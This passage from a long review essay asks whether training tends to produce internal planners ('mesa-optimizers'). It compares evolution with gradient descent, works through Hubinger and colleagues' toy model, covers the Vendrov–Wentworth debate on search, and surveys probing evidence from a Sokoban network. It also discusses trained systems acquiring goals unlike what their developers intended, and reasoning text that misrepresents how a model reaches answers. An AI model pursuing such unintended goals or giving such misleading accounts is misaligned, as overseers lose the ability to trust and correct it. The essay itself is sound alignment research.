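A storage limit can favour a model of the world over a list of responses without making search necessary. Suppose a thermostat serves 100 rooms that warm at different rates, and the gap between the current and target temperatures can take 100 values. A table of heating times needs 10,000 entries, while a model needs only 100 heating rates and a short procedure for using them. If the thermostat can store only 1,000 numbers, the model fits and the table doesn't. But the thermostat still doesn't need to search, because it can divide the temperature gap by the heating rate. Likewise, an image classifier that still works after being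 compressed a thousandfold does no planning.

Large networks can store much more information than the genome. A language model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and many models are bigger. Such a network can store far more ready-made responses, which by itself makes training somewhat less likely than evolution to produce a planner. The difference is probably small, since no network can store a table of every chess position either. But training also changes the weights directly, which makes a planner more likely. If planning would lower the loss, gradient descent can adjust the particular connections involved, whereas a mutation that changes a wiring rule may disturb many parts of the brain at once.

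### Does training correspond to evolution or to a lifetime?

The forum user CuriousApe11 (2023), in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, asked why people compare the two processes at all. Natural selection shaped the brain's architecture, initial connections and learning rule. Gradient descent is a learning rule that engineers choose, so it seems to correspond to the brain's learning rule rather than to natural selection.

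Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, had argued for much the same view in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) He compares evolution to the engineers, the genome to the code they write, a person's lifetime of learning to training, and the adult to the trained system.

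Byrnes rejects the forecast that an automated search will design a generally intelligent algorithm from scratch. Such an algorithm might contain a tree search, a procedure that examines branching sequences of possible actions, without the programmers knowing. He doubts this because engineers invented all the well-known learning algorithms themselves. Automated design suits a program that takes little compute to run but is very complicated, such as an image classifier, whereas a learning algorithm can occupy a supercomputer for weeks but rests on a few general principles. If each trial of a new algorithm took months, engineers would inspect the results and fix the problems rather than wait for the automated search to make its next small change.

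This argument is only against planners that nobody intended. Byrnes expects an AGI to act with foresight, and he thinks a learning algorithm can learn a chain of reasoning the same way it learns a sequence of actions. But he expects people to design that algorithm.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, also treats evolution as a process that builds learners. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI's abilities suddenly spread to many new areas and its developers' safety methods fail to keep up. People who expect one often point to the sudden rise of human civilization. Pope estimates that a brain makes two updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while natural selection takes a single step. In most species, he says, everything a generation learns is lost. Human culture saves some of it, and even if only one ten-thousandth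 survived, culture would still advance about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. AI developers don't discard a billion steps of learning before each small change to the design, so Pope sees no reason to expect the same jump in AI.

A reply, *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough*, calls part of Pope's argument misleading about evolutionary history. His claim that other animals pass on information only through their genes looks too strong, since bumblebees can learn to open a puzzle box from a trained companion. But the disagreement is about how suddenly abilities grow, and either side could be right about that whether or not trained networks plan.

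In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, Buckman proposes the opposite mapping, in which training corresponds to evolution and in-context learning corresponds to a person's lifetime of learning. In-context learning means picking up a task from examples or explanations in the model's input, with no change to its weights. A language model trains on several orders of magnitude more text than any person could read, much as natural selection drew on the experience of countless ancestors. Once trained, the model can learn from a handful of examples, as people do. Buckman concedes that the analogy fits badly in places, since language models have more weights than human DNA has letters, and a model at the start of a session knows far more than a newborn baby.

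Zador's view falls between these two. Animals get their abilities partly from their genes and partly from experience, so he thinks a network that starts with random weights has to acquire both kinds of ability during training. He suggests that "supervised evolution" would describe this about as accurately as "supervised learning".

| | Counterpart of evolution | Counterpart of a lifetime of learning |
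|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | Engineers designing the learning algorithm | Training |
| Buckman | Training | In-context learning |
| Zador | Part of what training does | The rest of what training does |

Zador's mapping is the best fit for the main training of a language model. Training has to turn random weights into a network that knows some chemistry, but babies don't start with random connections and genomes don't contain the facts of chemistry. Byrnes's mapping fits the way learning happens, through many small changes to connections in response to errors and rewards, though it fits a finished model less well if the weights stay fixed during use. Byrnes himself stresses that a person keeps revising what she knows while working on a question, whereas GPT-3, an early large language model, relied on weights that no longer changed.

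Buckman's mapping fits the use of a finished model better. Each session starts from the same weights, and what the model works out disappears at the end unless someone saves it, like the learning of Pope's animals. Some models now write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which makes a session look more like a short life. One reader of Pope's argument asked whether this brings back evolution's two levels. Another answered that training can respond to the contents of a chain, while natural selection can't write an animal's perceptions into its genes. The same reader added that the model doesn't start each chain from random weights.

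Byrnes sees a further obstacle to Buckman's kind of system. If training rewards a model for answering questions about a biology textbook, the model can either learn the textbook during the session or already know it. The more of the textbook it already knows, the less it gains from being able to learn during the session. Humans can't be born knowing the textbook because the genome is too small to hold it, a limit called the genomic bottleneck. Gradient descent has no such limit, although language models have acquired some ability to learn in context.

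How much we can learn about planning from the human case depends on the mapping. Under Buckman's, the human brain is a precedent for a trained network that plans during a session, because a selection process produced a brain that plans during its lifetime. Under Byrnes's, the precedent is a child who learns to plan. She starts with a brain that evolution had prepared, so we can't infer from her that a learning rule would produce a planner from random weights. Adopting Byrnes's mapping therefore weakens the evidence that training will produce planners, but doesn't provide evidence that it won't.

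### One network for many niches

Evolution produced many lineages, and each had to survive only in its own niche. Bacteria kept their feedback loops, while apes evolved larger brains. A training run, by contrast, usually produces a single network that has to handle every task in the training data.

Suppose there are ten tasks, and planning helps with only one. If a different lineage specializes in each task, nine lineages will do without planning. A single network that has to do all ten will benefit from planning, even if it rarely uses it. If planning would lower the loss by 0.5 on 1% of the training examples and make no difference to the rest, the average loss would fall by 0.005. Gradient descent could still achieve this small gain if a series of small weight changes, each lowering the loss, led to planning.

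An animal also has to feed its brain tissue even when the tissue is idle. In a network that does a fixed amount of computation per output, an idle planning circuit adds no computation, though it still takes up weights that could have done something else. Overall, training on a broad mix of tasks is more likely to produce a planner than evolution in a typical niche is, but training on one narrow task, such as labelling photographs, is not.

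Separate niches matter because lineages can split. In an online debate about whether selection is equivalent to gradient descent, a critic argued that a population on a complicated loss surface would soon split into branches and resemble many runs of gradient descent instead of one. The defender replied that his model ruled this out by assuming that genes eventually mix through the whole population. He thought speciation, the division of one species into two, was rare and largely irrelevant to the analogy.

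A loss with two valleys illustrates the disagreement:

$$L(w) = \tfrac{1}{4}w^4 - \tfrac{1}{2}w^2$$

Suppose the loss has valleys at $w = -1$ and $w = 1$, with a hump between them at 0. A network that starts at $w = 0.1$ slides down to 1 and stays there. A population spread around 0 has members on both sides of the hump, and selection draws the two halves apart. If the halves interbreed, many offspring land back near the hump, but each half can settle in its own valley if interbreeding stops.

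Evolution could produce both reflexive and planning organisms only because lineages split. Bacteria and apes, for example, share an ancestor. The defender may still be right that splits are too rare to affect the direction of a single step. A training run is more like one lineage that has to live in many niches at once than a whole planet of lineages. But developers train many networks and build on the designs that succeed, so the industry as a whole makes more attempts than any one run.

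### Rivals and developers

An animal's success depends on what its rivals do. A monkey that is cleverer than the rest of its troop can have more offspring by outwitting the others, but once the whole troop is clever, each monkey has to predict what the others will do. This competition can keep making prediction more valuable. A fixed set of training examples doesn't get harder as the network improves, so it doesn't create this pressure towards planning. Self-play does, and developers can achieve something similar by adding harder tasks.

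Developers also control how much feedback the system gets. In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue, the AI optimist Simplicia points out that natural selection responds only to reproductive success, whereas developers can supply billions of examples of the output they want. The pessimist, Doomimir, doubts that these examples determine what goes on inside the network. Their argument is about goals, but detailed feedback could also reduce the need for planning. A network trained on the correct next move at every step can copy the moves, while one rewarded only for finishing a long task benefits more from looking ahead.

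Developers' control over training can make a planner more or less likely, depending on what they reward. Mery and Kawecki used the same kind of control when they bred fruit flies to learn better. Developers who want a system to carry out long tasks can likewise create training tasks in which planning earns more reward.

If a system behaves badly, developers can add examples of the right behaviour and train it again, without waiting generations for a helpful mutation to spread. Gradient descent can also combine lessons from many attempts in one network, while sexual reproduction combines the genes of only two parents at a time. Sceptics reply that faster feedback doesn't make a crude process precise, and that developers still can't tell exactly which goals they have instilled. Neither argument is a reason to expect more or less planning.

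### Selective breeding

One critic of the comparison with natural selection has proposed selective breeding as a better one, because developers choose both the surroundings and the criterion for success. Dog breeders selected animals for behaving well around people rather than for general reproductive success, and over roughly ten thousand years they produced a species that mostly behaves well around people. On this view, developers who choose the right training data and rewards have a fair chance of getting the behaviour they want.

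Selective breeding can also produce traits the breeder didn't want. In *The Standard Analogy*, Doomimir mentions experimenters who selected insects for small subpopulations, hoping they would limit their own reproduction, and got insects that ate larvae. Selecting the chickens that laid the most eggs in a coop produced aggressive birds that made their neighbours lay fewer. Simplicia accepts these examples but thinks a breeder who considered the selection pressures carefully could have foreseen the results.

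Supporters of the breeding analogy also acknowledge that it has limits. Breeders have to wait for useful variation to appear, while gradient descent calculates a change for every weight. Simplicia adds that breeders work with traits their animals already have, and that breeding is too slow to build new adaptations from scratch, whereas a language model starts as a blank slate. Dogs' ancestors probably had much of whatever planning ability dogs have now before anyone began to breed them. Breeding is therefore a useful comparison for how a selector's choices shape an animal's dispositions, but not for how planning first arises.

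### The dispute over the 2025 book

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares use the evolutionary analogy in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book arguing that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Their chapter "You Don't Get What You Train For" starts from the fact that humans use contraception even though natural selection favored reproduction. They conclude that training an AI to behave well won't reliably make it want what its developers want.

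*Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the book's online supplement, says that natural selection and gradient descent both "blindly adjust inner parameters to produce a required outward behavior", but it also discusses how they differ. It suggests that the comparison might explain why the language models of about 2024 still seemed shallower than people.

The critic who prefers selective breeding as the comparison thinks the book holds evolution to the wrong standard. Dogs adapted to the homes and farms where people kept them, so nobody should expect them to maximize reproduction everywhere. Language models can also represent ideas such as human welfare, which no genome does, and the critic thinks training can connect those ideas to a model's motives. The supplement's partial reply is that a system can predict what drunk people will say without getting drunk, and imitate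 friendliness without becoming friendly. The critic agrees that understanding a value isn't the same as having it, so the remaining disagreement is about how reliably training can connect the two.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* disputes the argument that evolution corresponds to a loss function, humans don't want to minimize that loss, and AIs therefore won't want to minimize theirs. It objects that evolution isn't a person and has no goals, and that evolution produces a plan for growing many brains, while training produces one particular system. A genome might be unable to specify a goal as abstract as genetic fitness even if a set of brain connections could. In that case, evolution's failure to instil the goal would be very weak evidence that training will fail. The essay still accepts that selection can produce a system whose goals differ from the selection criterion.

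Several defenders of the comparison say this modest conclusion is all they need. You can't tell from a low loss how a system achieves it or what it will do in new situations, and they use human evolution as one example of this. Byrnes accepts it as an illustration but rejects the mapping from evolution to training. He told CuriousApe11 that a system trained with a reward needn't have the goal of maximizing it. Another defender replied that gradient descent has no goals either, so evolution's lack of goals can't be what makes the comparison fail.

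This defence is reasonable, but it treats the human case as an existence proof, which is a weaker claim than the one the book's critics are attacking. Most of the objections also leave the question of planning where it was:

| Objection | Effect on the argument about goals | Effect on the question of planning |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution has no goals for its products to depart from | Challenges talk of a mismatch | None |
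| Weights can hold abstract goals that a genome can't | Weakens the human case as a warning | None, though the storage limit behind it has a small effect |
| Developers select for behaviour in settings they choose, as breeders do | Suggests that they have more influence over goals | Depends on whether they reward planning |
| Training corresponds to a lifetime of learning | Replaces the evidence from evolution with evidence from human learning | Weakens the human brain as a precedent |
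| Evidence from trained networks is better than any analogy | Weakens both sides' analogies | The same |

The objection about direct evidence applies to both questions. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts that broad analogies may have been reasonable guides in 2005, when no comparable systems existed, but argues that even poor evidence from real AI systems is now more useful. The gain could be even larger for planning, because researchers can record every weight and intermediate value in a trained network but cannot observe how an extinct ape chose a route.

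## Which tasks and training methods favour an internal optimizer?

Tic-tac-toe can be played perfectly by following a few simple rules, without planning. Chess has far too many positions for that, and by 2019 the best chess programs combined learned heuristics with a hand-written search procedure. Hubinger and colleagues use these games to argue that both the task and the training method affect whether training produces an optimizer. They had little direct evidence from trained networks, so they offered hypotheses and a toy model. Later writers have disputed some of these hypotheses, and experiments on related questions provide evidence about others.

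### Work done in training and work done in use

Hubinger and colleagues measure optimization in bits, with one bit for each time a process halves the set of remaining candidates. Picking one policy out of 1,024 takes ten bits. A commenter on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the forum version of this part of their paper, couldn't see what gradient descent halves. Another reader suggested measuring the share of all possible weight settings that reach a loss at least as low as the trained model's. By that measure, if one setting in a million does, training has supplied about 20 bits.

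A system needs some minimum number of bits of optimization to do a task reliably. Training can supply them by tuning the system's heuristics, or the system can supply them by searching each time it acts. Developers usually use far more computation to train a network than to run it once, so it is often more efficient to do the work in training. But training has to find heuristics that suit every situation the system might meet, while a search only has to find a good action for the current one. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect search to help most where nearly every situation is new.

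### A toy model of variety

They put this argument into a formula:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left[\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x\right]$$

$N$ is the number of task instances, each of which needs a completely distinct policy. $P$ is the total number of bits that training supplies, which should be roughly proportional to the number of training steps. $x$ is the number of bits that the trained system adds by searching when it faces an instance, and $f(x)$ is the number of training bits needed to build a system that can search that well. Training divides the remaining $P - f(x)$ bits among the $N$ instances, but the system can apply all $x$ bits of search to whichever instance it meets. The model assumes that training leads to $x^*$, the value of $x$ that gives each instance the most bits in total, and that $f(x)$ can't exceed $P$.

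The paper gives no numbers, so this example uses $P = 1{,}000$ and $f(x) = x^2$. The total is largest when $1 - 2x/N = 0$, so the best $x$ is $N/2$. With ten instances, $x$ is 5, and each instance gets (1,000 − 25)/10 + 5 = 102.5 bits, barely more than the 100 it would get without search. With 60 instances, $x$ is 30, and each gets 31.7 bits, compared with 16.7 without search.

In this example, some search pays even when there is only one instance, because the first fraction of a bit costs almost nothing. Real search is unlikely to be so cheap to start. Hubinger and colleagues note that much of a search algorithm may have to be in place before it improves performance at all. Their formula has no term for this, but we can add a start-up cost of 200 bits for any search. The gain from searching is then

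$$x - \frac{200 + x^2}{N}$$

With $x = N/2$, this equals $N/4 - 200/N$, which is positive only when $N$ is above about 28.

The formula also leaves out the limit on a trained system's computing power for search, which the paper mentions in a footnote. If we also cap $x$ at 3, the gain is at most $3 - 209/N$, so search gives a net gain only when $N$ is above about 70.

| Instances ($N$) | Bits per instance without search | With search, original formula | With search, start-up cost added | With search, start-up cost and cap added |
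|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 102.5 | 82.5 | 82.1 |
| 40 | 25 | 35 | 30 | 22.8 |
| 60 | 16.7 | 31.7 | 28.3 | 16.2 |
| 100 | 10 | 31.6 | 28.3 | 10.9 |

The general pattern holds whatever numbers are chosen, though the thresholds change. More variety favours search, but search needs more variety to be worthwhile when it is hard to set up or computation is tightly limited.

### When one rule solves many tasks

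The most doubtful assumption in the model is that every instance needs a distinct policy. Someone who keeps one hand on the wall can get out of any maze whose walls are all connected, so 60 such mazes need only one policy. Or suppose the 60 instances fall into ten kinds, each solved by one policy. Training then divides its bits among ten policies instead of 60. Heuristics alone supply 100 bits, while a system that must first use some bits to set up search gets at most 82.5. $N$ should therefore count distinct solutions, which may be far fewer than the situations a system meets.

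Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that $N$ is vague. If one environment always has the same broad features with random details, and another has two very different kinds of instance, it isn't clear which has the larger $N$. Chess falls somewhere in between, since almost every game reaches a new position but advice such as "protect the king" applies in most games.

The model also assumes that the cost of building a searcher doesn't depend on the environment. A commenter on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* thought this plainly false, because an efficient searcher needs knowledge about its surroundings, or it will repeat work that training has already done. For example, finding the longest path through a network is very hard in general but easy if no path loops back. A reply on behalf of the paper conceded that the cost was only "relatively independent" of the environment, and argued that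 environments differ mainly in how much optimization they need. The commenter had the opposite intuition. If $f(x)$ rises quickly with $N$, more variety does not necessarily favour search.

If variety does favour optimizers, developers can make them less likely by training many narrow systems instead of one general one. Hubinger and colleagues suggest this and hope that the narrow systems together could still compete with a general one.

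### Short descriptions and simple solutions

Hubinger and colleagues' second argument for search can apply even when there is only one task. Suppose a maze has 1,000 junctions, with two ways to go at each. A list of the correct turns takes 1,000 bits and grows with the maze, while a program that can find a way through any maze stays the same length. So if training favours policies with short descriptions, it might produce a system that can solve every maze, even though the system was trained on only one. Compression helps only if the task has a pattern, so it would not help a classifier trained on random noise.

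The paper names several sources of pressure towards simple policies. Developers may penalize large weights or make parts of a network share them, and neural networks tend to fit simple functions even without a penalty. A large network can represent more kinds of algorithm, including search, while a small one has less room to store separate responses. Architecture also matters, because a table that stores the answer to each input separately will never be an optimizer, however big it is.

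Limits on running time instead favour heuristics prepared during training, because a search takes time whenever the system uses it. Hubinger and colleagues conjecture that neither the smallest circuit that solves a problem nor the one with the fewest sequential steps can be an optimizer. Pressure for a short program and pressure for a fast one can therefore have opposite effects, although people might describe both as pressure for simplicity.

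*Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* also suggests that predicting people could lead a system to contain an optimizer. People plan, so a system that can reason about their plans might reuse the same machinery to make its own. A commenter tested this argument by replacing "optimization" with "photosynthesis". Being able to reason about photosynthesis doesn't enable a system to photosynthesize. Arithmetic is a closer comparison, but the machinery for reasoning about its rules might still differ from the machinery for doing a sum. Another reply called the argument "pretty speculative".

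### Memorizing tasks or learning a method

Experiments with small networks support part of the argument about variety. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers, the type of network used in most language models, on many versions of a simple prediction problem (*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*). Each version had eight hidden numbers, and each answer was the sum of eight inputs weighted by those numbers, plus some noise. The network was given up to 16 examples from a version and had to predict each new answer from the earlier examples.

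A network can solve this by memorizing the versions of the task in its training data and working out which one it is facing, or by using ridge regression, a standard formula for estimating the hidden numbers whatever they are. With up to about 64 versions in training, the networks behaved like memorizers and did poorly on new versions. The threshold lay between 16,384 and 32,768 versions. Below it, more training examples per version brought the network closer to memorizing, and above it, closer to ridge regression.

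A penalty on large weights lowered the threshold, while adding layers or widening them raised it. Both results fit the idea that a network with less room for separate answers is more likely to learn a general method. But Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, studied a small transformer on a related task and rejected limited capacity as the explanation. They instead attribute the result to how quickly the parts of the network that memorize learn compared with the parts that generalize. The outcome of training would then depend partly on which solution the network reaches first.

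A network may not keep the first solution it learns. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) found that networks trained on a moderate number of versions of a task first behaved as if they had learned the general method, then switched to memorizing. They explain this as a trade-off between how well a strategy fits the data and how complex it is. Memorizing is more complex but fits the training data better, so it can replace the general method after enough training.

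These experiments show that variety can favour a general method over memorized answers, but they don't show that the method will be search. Ridge regression, for example, calculates its estimate directly, without comparing candidates.

### Search within a fixed computing budget

In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, Vendrov (2022) agrees that search is often the shortest program for a task, but denies that gradient descent selects much for short programs. Human programmers favour short programs because their own time costs more than a computer's. His extreme example is bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until the order is right. It is probably the shortest sorting program, but ten cards can be in 3,628,800 orders, so sorting them takes that many shuffles on average. A slightly longer program that inserts each card into its place needs at most 45 comparisons.

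Gradient descent usually trains a network with a fixed computing budget. Vendrov imagines one that can perform at most 50 sequential steps, with 100 million multiplications and additions per step and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Training adjusts the weights to make the best use of this budget, and any computation used for search is unavailable for better heuristics.

Suppose such a network plays a game with 30 possible moves at each turn. Looking three moves ahead means considering 27,000 positions. The network can perform 5 billion operations in total, or about 185,000 for each position. If it has to hold all the positions in memory at once, it has less than 4 bytes for each. A network that judges only the current position can use all 5 billion operations on it. Search would have to be very selective to compete.

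Vendrov therefore expects trained networks to be much less likely to search than people commonly think. His example is AlphaStar, a highly capable program that plays the strategy game *StarCraft II*. He thinks it very likely doesn't compare many possibilities before it acts, though this is a guess about its internal workings. He allows for exceptions, such as agents in randomized mazes, where no shortcuts exist and search may take little extra computation. He also makes an exception for natural selection, because the genomic bottleneck favours short descriptions.

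His argument is only about search. He thinks gradient descent could well produce controllers, including complicated ones that represent a goal. The 2019 definition doesn't count these controllers as optimizers.

### Wentworth's general-purpose search

Wentworth replied two days later that people who doubt the value of search often have too crude a picture of it. In *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022), he defines general-purpose search as a process that takes any of a wide range of goals and returns a plan that achieves it or scores well on it. It needn't list complete plans and throw out the bad ones.

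His example is someone planning a grocery trip. There are plenty of shops but not much free time, so she looks for a gap in her calendar before thinking about shops. Frozen food has to go home quickly, so she picks a gap at the end of the day. She then chooses a shop on her route. Each constraint rules out many plans at once, so she never has to compare whole trips.

A planner can produce heuristics for unfamiliar problems by ignoring some of their constraints. In a maze, for example, it can ignore the walls. If the exit is 3 squares east and 4 squares north, the straight-line distance is 5. A search that first explores the squares with the shortest straight-line distance to the exit will often avoid many useless paths. The same method can supply heuristics for many other problems. Search can also break a problem into smaller ones. A route from Los Angeles to Seattle might go through Sacramento,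 and the same procedure can plan both legs if it accepts any start and destination.

Wentworth also defends the claim that training favours compact policies. If a policy needs fewer weights to have particular values, more settings of the whole network produce it, because the other weights can vary freely. For example, in a network with 20 weights that can each take only two values, a policy that fixes 10 weights has 1,024 possible settings, while one that fixes 15 has only 32. A process that starts from random settings should be more likely to find the first policy.

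Commenting on Wentworth's post, Vendrov changed his mind about part of this. He thought the possibility of a general method for producing heuristics was a strong argument that training would select for efficient search. He found the point about smaller problems even stronger, but only for recurrent networks, which feed their results back into themselves. He still rejected the argument from compactness, because training with a penalty on large weights favours a small sum of squared weights, which isn't the same as a short description. He also pointed out that developers could shrink large language models only about twofold before they became much worse, although one would expect them to shrink far more if most weights were free to vary.

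Lucius Bushnaq, another commenter, answered that half the directions being free would already be a lot, and that a free direction might involve many weights at once, so developers couldn't simply delete the spare weights. He had some mathematics suggesting that small weights and short descriptions might be nearly equivalent. Vendrov said he would change his mind if the two exerted roughly the same pressure. The compactness argument therefore depends largely on whether they do, a mathematical question that the exchange left open.

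Vendrov and Wentworth disagree partly about what "search" means. Vendrov reserves the word for processes that evaluate multiple candidates, and he objected that Wentworth's definition would include the standard method for solving a set of linear equations, which calculates the answer directly. Under the 2019 definition, the person buying groceries is an optimizer because she compares times and shops, even if only a few, but a system that only solves equations this way is not.

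Thane Ruthenis added an argument for search that doesn't depend on compactness. Agents in the real world often meet situations they couldn't have memorized a response to, and if failure is fatal, selection directly favours those that can solve new problems. Training can exert a similar pressure when it rarely repeats an example. Wentworth agreed that his post had missed this. Ruthenis's argument is probably better than the one from compactness, although learned heuristics can sometimes handle new situations too.

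### Writing down intermediate steps

Both sides' arguments change if a model can write down intermediate steps before it answers. A transformer writes one token at a time and runs the whole network for each one. If one run allows 50 sequential steps, as in Vendrov's example, writing 1,000 tokens allows up to 50,000. The model can also read what it has already written, which gives it a form of recurrence. This makes Vendrov's reason for limiting the argument about smaller problems much weaker.

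Hubinger and colleagues had a similar effect in mind when they listed memory among the conditions that favour optimizers. A system that can store intermediate results can spread its search over several passes. In the toy model, this raises the cap on $x$. With the start-up cost of 200, raising the cap from 3 to 10 lowers the threshold from about 70 instances to 30.

A model can write out many steps without searching, just as a person doing long division follows a fixed procedure. The text would be evidence of search if it proposed several approaches, predicted where each would lead and chose between them. A model that searches in its text may also have less need to search within a single run. Similarly, Hubinger and colleagues argue that learning a search procedure brings less benefit when engineers have already built a good one into the system.

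### What a capable agent must know about the world

A planner needs a model that predicts the results of its actions. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that any agent capable of pursuing a wide enough range of goals must contain the information in such a model, however it was trained. The proof makes the following assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which one it is in.
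- The agent can get from any state to any other.
- The chances that each action leads to each result don't change over time.
- The agent has at least two possible actions, and always acts the same way given the same history and goal.
- For goals that require up to $n$ stages in order, its chance of success is at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible chance.

Let $p$ be the true probability that some action in some state leads to a particular next state. Someone who knows only how the agent acts when given various goals can then calculate an estimate $\hat{p}$ with

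$$|\hat{p} - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If the true probability is 0.5 and a perfect agent can handle goals with 51 stages, the error is at most 0.1, and with 5,001 stages it is at most 0.01. Even an agent that achieves half the best possible success rate must contain an accurate model if it can handle goals with enough stages.

The proof works by giving the agent choices between two incompatible goals. Suppose, in a simplified version, that pressing a button opens a door 30% of the time. The agent can aim for the door to open at most 20 times in 100 presses, or more than 20 times. A good agent will choose the second goal. If the dividing line is 40, it will choose the first. An observer can move the line to find where the choice switches, which will be close to 30, and so estimate the probability from the agent's choices alone.

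Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover any useful information about these probabilities from the policy of an agent that is perfect at achieving single-step goals, so the theorem applies only to goals that take several steps. They also tested a version of their method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption about success, but the recovered models still had low average error. The theorem's restriction to fully visible environments may not be essential either, since *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents with incomplete information and to less general agents than the original theorem required.

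An agent can have a model without using it to search. The theorem shows that the agent's policy contains the information in a model, but Richens and colleagues stress that it doesn't show that the agent uses this information to plan. An enormous table listing the best action for every history and goal would satisfy the theorem. An observer could calculate the model from the table, but an agent using the table would only look up actions, without predicting outcomes or comparing options.

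The theorem still makes search more plausible, because an agent with an accurate model already has one of the main parts of a planner. It may need only a small additional procedure to use the model for new goals, which would make planning easier for training to produce. But the proof doesn't imply that training will add that procedure, and an agent without it must already perform well by some other means.

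### Learning when to plan

A system that can plan may do better if it plans only some of the time. In *When to Plan*, Labiosa and Hanna (2026) trained a controller to choose between a fast reflex and a slower planner. The planner could make short, medium or long plans using an accurate model of the environment. The reflex used four neural networks that had learned to imitate the planner on half of the layouts in each test.

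Every action took one unit of time, and planning $k$ steps ahead took an extra $\alpha k$ units, with $\alpha$ normally set at 0.5. A ten-step plan therefore took 5 units to make and 10 to carry out. This total of 15 was better than a reflex that needed 20 steps to reach the goal, but worse than one that needed 12.

The controller didn't see the layout itself. It received the distance to the goal, its own previous choice and a measure of the reflex networks' uncertainty, together with a short history of all three. In every environment, it did better on average than always using the reflex or always making plans of one length:

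| Task | Average time cost with the learned controller | Always reflex | Best single plan length | Share of the controller's choices that were reflexes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing boxes to targets | 24.3 | 133.0 | 44.7 | 44% |
| Finding a key and opening a door | 25.1 | 135.2 | 27.2 | 24% |
| Moving a robot arm around obstacles | 12.2 | 132.4 | 30.0 | 77% |
| Crossing a maze | 19.3 | 56.2 | 24.5 | 51% |
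| Moving freely to a location | 39.6 | 140.8 | 41.2 | 20% |

The advantage was large in the box task, where one bad push could make the goal unreachable. The controller used the uncertainty measure to decide when to use the reflex, and removing that measure raised its average cost in the task from 24.3 to 73.9.

Labiosa and Hanna then varied how long planning took and what share of the layouts were familiar. When planning took longer, the controller used the reflex more often, sometimes even in layouts where the reflex performed worse, because saving time outweighed the benefit of a better action. It also used the reflex more as the share of familiar layouts grew, and stopped planning altogether when every layout was familiar.

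Random noise in the actions also reduced planning. A small amount raised the share of reflexes from about 45% to 70% and cut long plans from roughly 20% of choices to 5%. The system carried out each plan to the end without checking it, so early errors could spoil the later steps. With still more noise, short and medium plans became slightly more common again, since half the layouts were still unfamiliar to the reflex. A planner that could revise its plan after every step might have lost less from the noise.

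Labiosa and Hanna supplied the planner and gave it a perfect model, so their study doesn't show that training will produce one. It does show how computing limits can affect how much a system plans once it has a planner. In a final experiment on the box, key and maze tasks, the reflex networks kept learning from the planner's plans. As they improved, the controller planned less and less, until it relied entirely on reflexes.

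## Have trained networks been found to plan?

Labiosa and Hanna's system could plan because they gave it a planner. Other researchers have looked for planning in networks that weren't designed to plan. They have found good evidence in a network that plays a box-pushing puzzle, narrower evidence in a chess network, and mixed evidence in language models that answer without writing out their reasoning. When models do write out their reasoning, the text sometimes shows them searching, but it isn't always a reliable guide to how they reach an answer.

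### What counts as evidence

A network that plans should do better with extra computing time, because a longer search can find a better plan. Its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, should also contain some information about its planned moves. If the network relies on that information, altering it should change what the network does.

Researchers usually look for a trace of planning with a probe, a simple formula fitted to predict something about a network's future behaviour from its activations. A probe that predicts accurately is weak evidence of planning by itself, because the probe may be computing the prediction rather than reading it from the network. For example, if a knight can obviously capture a queen, a formula given only the board position could predict the capture. Researchers therefore compare the probe with one fitted to the raw input, or to the activations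 of a copy of the network with random weights.

A system's future can also be predictable when it has no plan. A robot that keeps one hand on the wall of a maze decides one step at a time, yet anyone who knows the shape of the walls can predict its next twenty turns. If the robot's activations encode that shape, a probe could use them to predict the same turns. A network may also contain information that never affects its output. Altering the activations is a better test than probing alone because it can show whether the network uses the information the probe finds.

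### A network that learned to push boxes

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player must push every box on a small grid onto a target. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make a level impossible to finish. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network on 900,000 computer-generated levels with four boxes each. They rewarded it for putting boxes on targets and finishing levels, but gave it no model of the game and no planning procedure.

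The network's memory has the same layout as the board. In the version that later researchers studied, it has three layers of 32 channels each, and each channel holds one number per square. Each update recalculates a square's numbers partly from those of its neighbours, using the same weights for every square, and a shortcut passes a summary of the whole board to every square. The network goes through its three layers three times before each move, making nine updates in a row, and keeps its memory between moves.

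After a billion steps of training, the network solved 99% of levels it had never seen. A large network without memory solved 96%. Two networks with planning built into their structure did worse. One that simulated possible futures solved 84%, and one that copied a standard planning calculation solved 56%. Guez and colleagues also made the trained network wait for up to ten steps at the start of a level while it kept updating its memory. This raised its success on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%, but didn't help a simpler network whose memory wasn't laid out like the board.

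Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour, as coping with new situations, learning from little data and making good use of extra time. Their results were consistent with planning, but a network might also use extra time only to carry information from one side of the board to the other.

The experiments also tested how much the variety of levels matters. With 10,000 training levels instead of 900,000, the network's success rate was 6.5 points lower on new levels than on familiar ones. For a smaller version, with one layer and one update per move, the gap was 33.5 points. In Raventós and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, adding layers made networks more likely to memorize. The results may differ because the larger Sokoban network had more computing time for each move as well as more room to store answers.

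### A plan that researchers could read and rewrite

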